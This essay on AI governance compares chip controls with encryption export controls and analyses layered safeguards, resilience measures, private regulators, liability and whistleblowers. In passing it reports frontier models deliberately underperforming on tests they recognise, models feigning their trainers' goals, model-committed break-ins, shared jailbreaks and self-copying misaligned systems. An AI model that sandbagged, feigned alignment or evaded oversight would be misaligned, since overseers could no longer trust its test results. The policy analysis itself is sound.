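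The American export controls on encryption had no such obstacle to back them up. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use strong encryption to hide their messages, so in the early 1990s the United States treated it as a munition. Companies could generally export encryption software only if it used short keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to find one such key in eight days.

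People abroad could already get strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann had released a free program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon left the country over the internet. Supporters later exported its source code legally as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000. For years, the controls had mainly weakened security for customers who bought American products. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

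| | Physical bottleneck | Cost of another copy | Cost of the dangerous level over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | High | Still high |
| Strong encryption | None beyond an ordinary computer | Almost nothing | Low from the start |
| Training the best AI model | Hundreds of thousands of advanced chips | High, unless the weights leak | Rises each year |
| Matching an older model | Fewer chips each year | High, unless the weights leak | Falls about threefold a year |
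| Running published weights | A few chips | Almost nothing | Falls |

### Do chips make AI more like uranium?

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. They point out that training compute has a correlation above 95% with a model's performance on standard tests. A group without many chips therefore cannot train a model that competes with the best.

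This is strong evidence about the frontier, but it does not show that a given dangerous ability will always need the same number of chips. Physics sets a minimum for the fissile material in a nuclear bomb, and nobody has found a comparable minimum for AI. If better algorithms cut the requirement threefold each year, a training run that uses 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 of the same chips in four years and only eight chips in less than nine years. Faster chips would shorten those periods. Once someone publishes the weights, controlling the model almost immediately becomes like controlling encryption.

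A chip control is still worth having at the frontier, because it limits how many organisations a regulator has to watch for loss of control. Toner also sees promise in features that report a chip's location, if governments use them to verify an agreement between the United States and China. She doubts that these features would stop terrorists.

### The price of a gate that works

A gate that works also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei, who wants to slow progress down, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, even a few months' delay would mean many more deaths. His waiting period would delay these benefits less than a ban on release, because it restricts only the use of a new model to improve later ones, and doctors could use the model in the meantime.

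Scarcity also gives power to whoever controls access. During the restriction on Mythos Preview, a private company chose which organisations could defend themselves with the strongest hacking model, and in June the government cut off some of those organisations. A long restriction would matter more if the models also gave their holders a large economic or military advantage. Giving more trusted users access reduces this problem but makes leaks more likely.

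The pressure to widen a gate grows as the capability gets cheaper. Inspecting a few enormous data centres intrudes on hardly anyone's private life, but finding everyone with eight chips would mean monitoring small businesses, universities and eventually home computers. Officials would find it hard to stop extending the monitoring, since each extension would seem a small step from the last and any attack would bring demands for another. A legislature could limit this by giving controls on a fixed capability an expiry date and requiring the agency to show, before each renewal, what defenders had repaired since the previous one.

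## Do several safeguards hold better than one?

A regulatory check on frontier AI and a programme to repair hospital computers can both fail, but usually for different reasons, so a country with both should be safer than a country with only one. Engineers call this layered defence, or defence in depth, and have long used it in nuclear plants and aircraft. The benefit depends mainly on how often the layers fail together.

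### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known image of layered defence comes from the psychologist James Reason's *Human error* (2000), which compares each barrier against an accident to a slice of Swiss cheese. The slices have holes, which in real defences keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice seldom matters because the next slice stops the accident. Harm occurs when holes in many slices briefly line up.

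Some holes come from active failures, which are mistakes or violations by people in direct contact with the system. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Other holes come from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers create, often years before an accident. Examples include understaffing and alarms that nobody trusts.

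AI governance has both active failures and latent conditions. The contractor's employee who reportedly helped outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview committed an active failure. The EU's decision to leave a parent model's training compute out of the student model's total is a latent condition. Reason thinks active failures are hard to foresee, but people can find and fix latent conditions before anything goes wrong. Legislators should therefore look for latent conditions first.

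### Three layers at 10%

Suppose that three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and that their failures are independent. The probability that all three fail together is

P = 0.1³ = 0.1%

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time with a single technique that fails 1% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if they always fail in the same circumstances, they all fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

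Real safeguards lie between these extremes. Suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures come from a common cause that defeats all three at once. Then

P ≈ 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08³ ≈ 2%

The 2.05% failure rate for three layers with a shared weakness is about a fifth of the rate for one layer, but twenty times the rate for three independent layers. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower it only to 2.00%. Keeping three layers but halving the share of failures with a common cause would lower it to about 1.1%. Once a regime has a few layers, removing a shared weakness reduces failures much more than adding another layer that has it.

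These figures describe accidents better than attacks. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that Reason's image emphasises randomness rather than deliberate action, whereas a hacker looks for holes. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of passing all three independent layers, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt, and can reuse whatever beat the earlier ones, needs about ten tries per layer, or 30 in total. Layers work much better against attackers if they also limit the number of attempts, for example by closing accounts after repeated violations.

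### What AI safeguards have in common

The most obvious common cause of failure is the developer's own reports, because every check in the *Certified Safe* scheme starts from them. Adding an auditor who reads the company's documents, or an insurer who uses them to set a premium, does little if the documents are wrong.

Safeguards can also fail together when they rely on the same set of experts. If the agency's testers, the outside auditors and the company's safety staff all trained in the same few laboratories, they will tend to use the same tests and miss the same flaws. Using AI to check AI may make this worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, drawing on 23 models, wrote 48 versions of one program. Many of the versions failed on the same inputs, as human programmers' versions did in a well-known 1980s experiment.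 *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

Several layers may also answer to one political authority. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which contains both the export-control bureau and CAISI, blocked Anthropic's models, tested the new safeguards and decided when to lift the block. An administration that wanted to favour or punish a company could influence all three steps. Courts, state governments and foreign regulators are more independent but slower.

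The hardest common cause of failure to remove is a dangerous capability that nobody has measured. If the tests miss it, the agency does not demand tighter security, the auditor does not ask about it and health officials get no warning. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, cites evidence that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, which could mislead every organisation that relies on those tests. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA is less exposed, because it checks orders regardless of the model's test results.

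Dung and Mai examined whether seven techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend would fail for the same reasons. They checked each technique against seven conditions that might defeat it, such as a model pretending to share its trainers' goals. The techniques that are cheapest to add to current models, including training on human or AI feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Two more expensive techniques shared far fewer, but companies have the least reason to adopt them. The analysis is theoretical, with no measurements, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It still gives good reason to doubt that each training technique a company adds is an independent layer of safety.

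### Avoid, defend, remedy

A layer is most likely to be independent of a gate if it still works after the gate has failed. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) uses the term adaptation for such measures, which are meant to reduce the harm from a capability that has already spread. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on frontier developers and chips. Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim, who co-wrote it, had also written leading papers in favour of those controls.

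Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds. If a terrorist group wanted to use AI to attack a power grid, they would work as follows:

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through international agreements to track and prosecute the attackers.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example when engineers find and patch the grid's software flaws first.
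- Remedy limits the damage from an attack that succeeds, with backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid and compensation for victims.

If safeguards at three stages each halved the risk or damage at their own stage, expected harm would fall to an eighth, even if every attacker had the model. The stages also depend on different people, so a software flaw that the engineers missed would not stop a hospital's generator from starting.

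Governments would have to repeatedly assess the risks, choose responses, implement them and measure the results. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that this can be slow, noting that society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. They use their examples to illustrate the framework and make no claim about how well any particular measure would work.

### The resilience programme

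Narayanan and Kapoor, who called reliance on nonproliferation brittle, propose a similar programme, which they call resilience. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they sort its policies into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. The second builds expertise, for example by hiring technical staff into government. The third covers specific defences, such as early-warning systems and incident reports. They argue that all of these would help however AI turns out.

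The fourth group includes open model releases and wider access to AI for defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it cautiously, but concede that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. An open release gives defenders a tool but removes any restrictions on access to that model, so it replaces one layer of protection with another. People who fear loss of control can support the first three groups and reject the fourth.

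In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan apply the programme to biological weapons. A model may supply instructions, but an attacker must still obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Screening works equally well whether an attacker uses a closed model, a stolen one or a textbook.

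Tests of DNA screening have had mixed results. In 2023 a team led by Kevin Esvelt at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that several screening programs had missed AI-redesigned versions of toxins. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening therefore worked poorly in 2023, but testers could find its flaws and software makers could fix many of them without any AI developer's cooperation.

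For cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan would extend AI-assisted testing and paid bug reports to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They point to fuzzers, programs that search software for flaws by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers found flaws far faster than people could and were free to download, yet they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to the systems under test. But a small hospital with no security staff cannot do much with a list of 200 flaws, and Project Glasswing's repair backlog suggests that funding the search for flaws is of little use unless repairs are funded too.

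Neither essay reports a measured effect for the programme as a whole. The evidence is for individual parts of the programme, and it is much better for software tools than for help to hospitals or schools.

### Regulators that compete for clients

Adaptation does little about capture, since a weak regulator can still approve models it should refuse. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes dividing the regulator's job among competing private companies. Hadfield developed this idea of "regulatory markets" with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a market would regulate. It would work in four steps.

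1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which design their own tests and rules for achieving that outcome.
3. Each AI developer must sign up with one of them and meet its requirements.
4. The government checks whether the private regulators are achieving the outcome, and suspends or withdraws the licence of any that are not.

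Hadfield argues that governments know too little about frontier AI to write detailed rules, and that a market in private regulation would attract investment in better tests. The nearest American precedent is FINRA, a private body that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA has no competitors, however, so it is a precedent only for private regulation.

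Private regulators might attract clients by being lenient. Hadfield replies that losing its licence would end a regulator's whole business, and that private firms can afford experts whom companies would find harder to mislead. On this view, capture is probably no more likely than with a public agency, and may be less likely. But Hadfield also says that the system's integrity depends entirely on how well the government oversees the private regulators. A captured or ignorant government would therefore be a common cause of failure for all the regulators.

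Hadfield's reply is strongest where the government can observe outcomes, such as self-driving car accidents, and much weaker for rare catastrophes. Suppose a lenient regulator's clients had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. After five years, the regulator would still have a 90% chance of a clean record, and officials could not tell it from a good one by results alone. They would have to judge its tests directly, which requires the expertise the market was meant to supply.

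Hadfield's separate proposal for a national register of frontier models deals with bypass. Developers would disclose a model's size, training data, test results and known risks to the government in confidence. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do for hiring people not authorised to work. A developer that hid its model from the government would also have to hide it from its customers. The scheme would not reveal a model that a company never sells.

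*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. Developers could choose a licensed private regulator, which would audit them once a year. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits (private claims for compensation) over harm caused by users who misuse their models. A developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully. It would remain liable for its own use of a model, so the protection would not cover a break-in like the one OpenAI's models committed in July 2026.

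Ball proposes a way to discourage private regulators from being lenient. If the government withdraws a regulator's licence, all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits, so a careful company has a reason to leave a regulator that certifies careless ones. But officials may hesitate to carry out this threat. There are so few frontier companies that one regulator might cover half the industry, and withdrawing its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once.

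Ball's scheme also gives up much of one layer, liability, to gain another. Amodei's plan would keep companies liable even when they complied with the law. Ball suggests a possible compromise that would shield companies from liability only for harms below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Companies could then still be sued for the largest harms, where a second layer matters most. Ball and Hadfield both propose designs but report no trial results.

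### Borrowing from bank supervision

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound on its own and paid less attention to risks that many banks shared. The Basel III rules that followed made banks hold more capital against riskier assets and let regulators raise the requirement during credit booms. Mehta proposes a similar "macro-prudential" system for AI, which would monitor the whole sector. It would start with the models that companies use internally, which most rules cover poorly.

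The system has two layers. In the first, company staff, outside testers and government evaluators report dangerous capabilities or security failures to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes the reports to specialist groups that have already agreed how to respond. In the second, the worse a model scores on three measures, the more precautions the company must take, such as tighter isolation or more independent audits.

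The first measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk, which estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A and R run from 0 to 1 and compare the model's autonomy and reach with the highest in the industry. A model with 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1 would score about 3.8 × 10²⁴. If the company then connected the model to many more of its systems, raising its reach to 0.5, the score would rise fivefold, but a compute threshold would not reflect the change because the model had no further training.

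The second counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. Under Mehta's illustrative weighting, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers count as 1,000 if they can inspect the model's weights, but only 200 if they have the same access as an ordinary customer. The third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

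Mehta's coordinator would also look for problems shared by several companies, such as a kind of jailbreak that works on models from two laboratories. This could have helped with the break-ins of 2026. A coordinator could have asked every frontier company to search its records as soon as OpenAI reported its incident, instead of leaving Anthropic to do so on its own initiative. The coordinator could not have acted on Anthropic's first case in April, because nobody had noticed it at the time.

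Companies would have reasons to understate their models' autonomy and reach, just as banks have chosen favourable assumptions about their assets. The Basel rules limit this with a floor, which stops a bank's own risk estimate from falling below 72.5% of the standard one. Mehta similarly proposes using standard scoring tables and letting outsiders audit the scores. This would reduce reliance on developers' reports but not end it.

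Mehta acknowledges other limits to the comparison with banking. AI capability does not appear on a balance sheet that an accountant can check, and regulators needed decades to build the reporting systems that measure links between banks. Mehta's proposed American hosts, the export-control bureau and CAISI, have no power to require such reports, and both belong to the Commerce Department. Mehta warns that a government could use the system to coerce companies, and suggests limits on the use of the data, court review and an expiry date. Mehta reports no experiments but proposes exercises that would measure, for example, how quickly the coordinator identifies a serious report.

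### Lawsuits, employees and assigned auditors

Liability can work even if the regulator has approved the model, because a court decides the case after seeing what went wrong. Liability also gives a company a reason to prevent harms that no rule covers. Under a negligence standard, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the company pays however careful it was.

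Ball doubts that lawsuits are a good way to govern AI development. Most cases are dismissed or settled and so set no precedent, and juries award very different sums for similar harms. Only about half of the money reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the American vaccine compensation programme, which replaces lawsuits with an administrative process. Ball also argues that blaming a developer for every misuse of a general-purpose model is like blaming a power company for every crime that involves electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor add that victims may struggle to prove what caused the harm.

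These arguments are stronger against relying on liability alone than against keeping it as one layer. A more serious limit is that a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer with $20 billion could cover only 2% of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst harms. Liability also does not deter an anonymous criminal who has downloaded a model's weights.

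Employees can reveal what a company has hidden from its regulator if they can speak without losing their jobs. Evidence from other industries is encouraging. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 cases at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) and found that employees had exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the securities regulator 7%. Nobody has comparable figures for AI companies.

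California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. It forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so it would give little help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers. It also doesn't protect an engineer on another team who discovers a problem by chance. Legislators could easily fix both gaps.

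Of these measures, assigning auditors has the best experimental support, from the factory audits in Gujarat. An AI agency could also assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund, but there are so few qualified organisations that the same auditor would soon examine every frontier company and might miss the same flaw in each. Assigning two teams with different methods would cost more, but they would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

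### Matching layers to failures

None of these layers deals with all three ways in which a gate fails.

| Added layer | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Bypass and diffusion, since it works whichever model the attacker has | Suppliers that do not screen, and weak screening rules won by industry lobbying |
| Repairs and backups for hospitals and power grids | Bypass and diffusion | Capture of the AI regulator, and institutions that never make the repairs |
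| Competing private regulators | Capture, if the government oversees them well | Diffusion, and developers outside the system |
| National register of models | Bypass by developers that sell their models | Diffusion, capture, and models that are never sold |
| Macro-prudential supervision | Bypass through internal use, and flaws that several companies share | Diffusion beyond the companies it covers, and capture of the coordinator |
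| Liability | Capture, because courts can act when an agency does not | Diffusion to people whom nobody can identify or who cannot pay |
| Whistleblower protection | Bypass through false reports, and capture | Diffusion, and dangers that no employee has noticed |
| Assigned auditors | Bypass through false reports, and capture of auditors by their clients | Diffusion, and dangers that the tests miss |

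Only the first two layers in the table still work well after a capability has spread, and neither prevents capture of the AI regulator. A sensible package would therefore include at least one of those two and at least one of the others. Three layers that all rely on monitoring the developer would do almost nothing after an open-weight release.

### Who is responsible, and who pays?

With many layers, everyone may assume that somebody else will catch the problem. If carelessness raised the failure rate of each of three independent layers from 10% to 20%, the combined rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.8%. If a fifth of the failures shared a cause, it would rise from 2% to 4.4%. Legislators can limit this carelessness by naming one organisation responsible for each layer and having testers check the layers separately. Reason would add that investigators should ask why the defences failed before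 asking who blundered, because staff who expect blame stop reporting mistakes. But Reason also wants a clear line between blameless and blameworthy acts, and a company that hides a test result is blameworthy.

Extra layers also cost money, which burdens small firms most. Mehta would reserve the strictest requirements for the largest companies and give start-ups simpler rules. Extra layers can also cause delays. If three independent approvals each wrongly delayed 10% of safe models, together they would delay 27% of them. Most downstream defences avoid this problem because they give nobody a veto over a model.

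Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that those resilience defences do not burden AI companies, but hospitals and taxpayers then have to pay for protection against products that others sell. Ball calls it unjust to make law enforcement and taxpayers bear the whole burden of misuse. A levy on frontier developers could pay for repairs without giving an agency any new power to block models.

A harder objection is that governments may be unable to run so many programmes. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well. They suspect this is partly why a single order to a few companies looks attractive. But a single safeguard also needs competent staff, and Ball reports that even the export-control bureau, whose work has support from both parties, was short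 of money and used outdated computer systems.

Even weak governments can gain something from resilience, because partial progress still helps. Repairing a third of hospitals protects those hospitals whatever happens to the others, whereas a regulatory check that stops two of three developers may protect nobody if the third publishes its model's weights.

### Harm that nobody can absorb

That advantage disappears when the harm spreads by itself or cannot be undone. An engineered virus that infects one city can reach even the hospitals that prepared for it. Bernardi and colleagues worry that some damage could become permanent before institutions can adapt. Mehta notes that a central bank can lend to failing banks in a crisis, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a misaligned system that is copying itself.

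Narayanan and Kapoor reply that secure infrastructure and ordinary controls on important decisions would also protect against misaligned AI, which they consider a speculative danger. They are probably right about a system that needs to break into poorly defended computers, but their reply is much less convincing for one that is better than every defender at finding flaws. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent layers for general-purpose AI but says defence in depth is unlikely to be enough on its own.

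For such harms, most of the protection has to come before release, from layers that tend to rely on the same developer reports and tests. Suppose one model a year could cause an irreversible catastrophe if every layer failed. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 1% with three independent layers, but 18% with the common cause from the earlier example. A government that measured training compute itself and ran its own tests, using different methods from the companies', would directly reduce two of the common causes.
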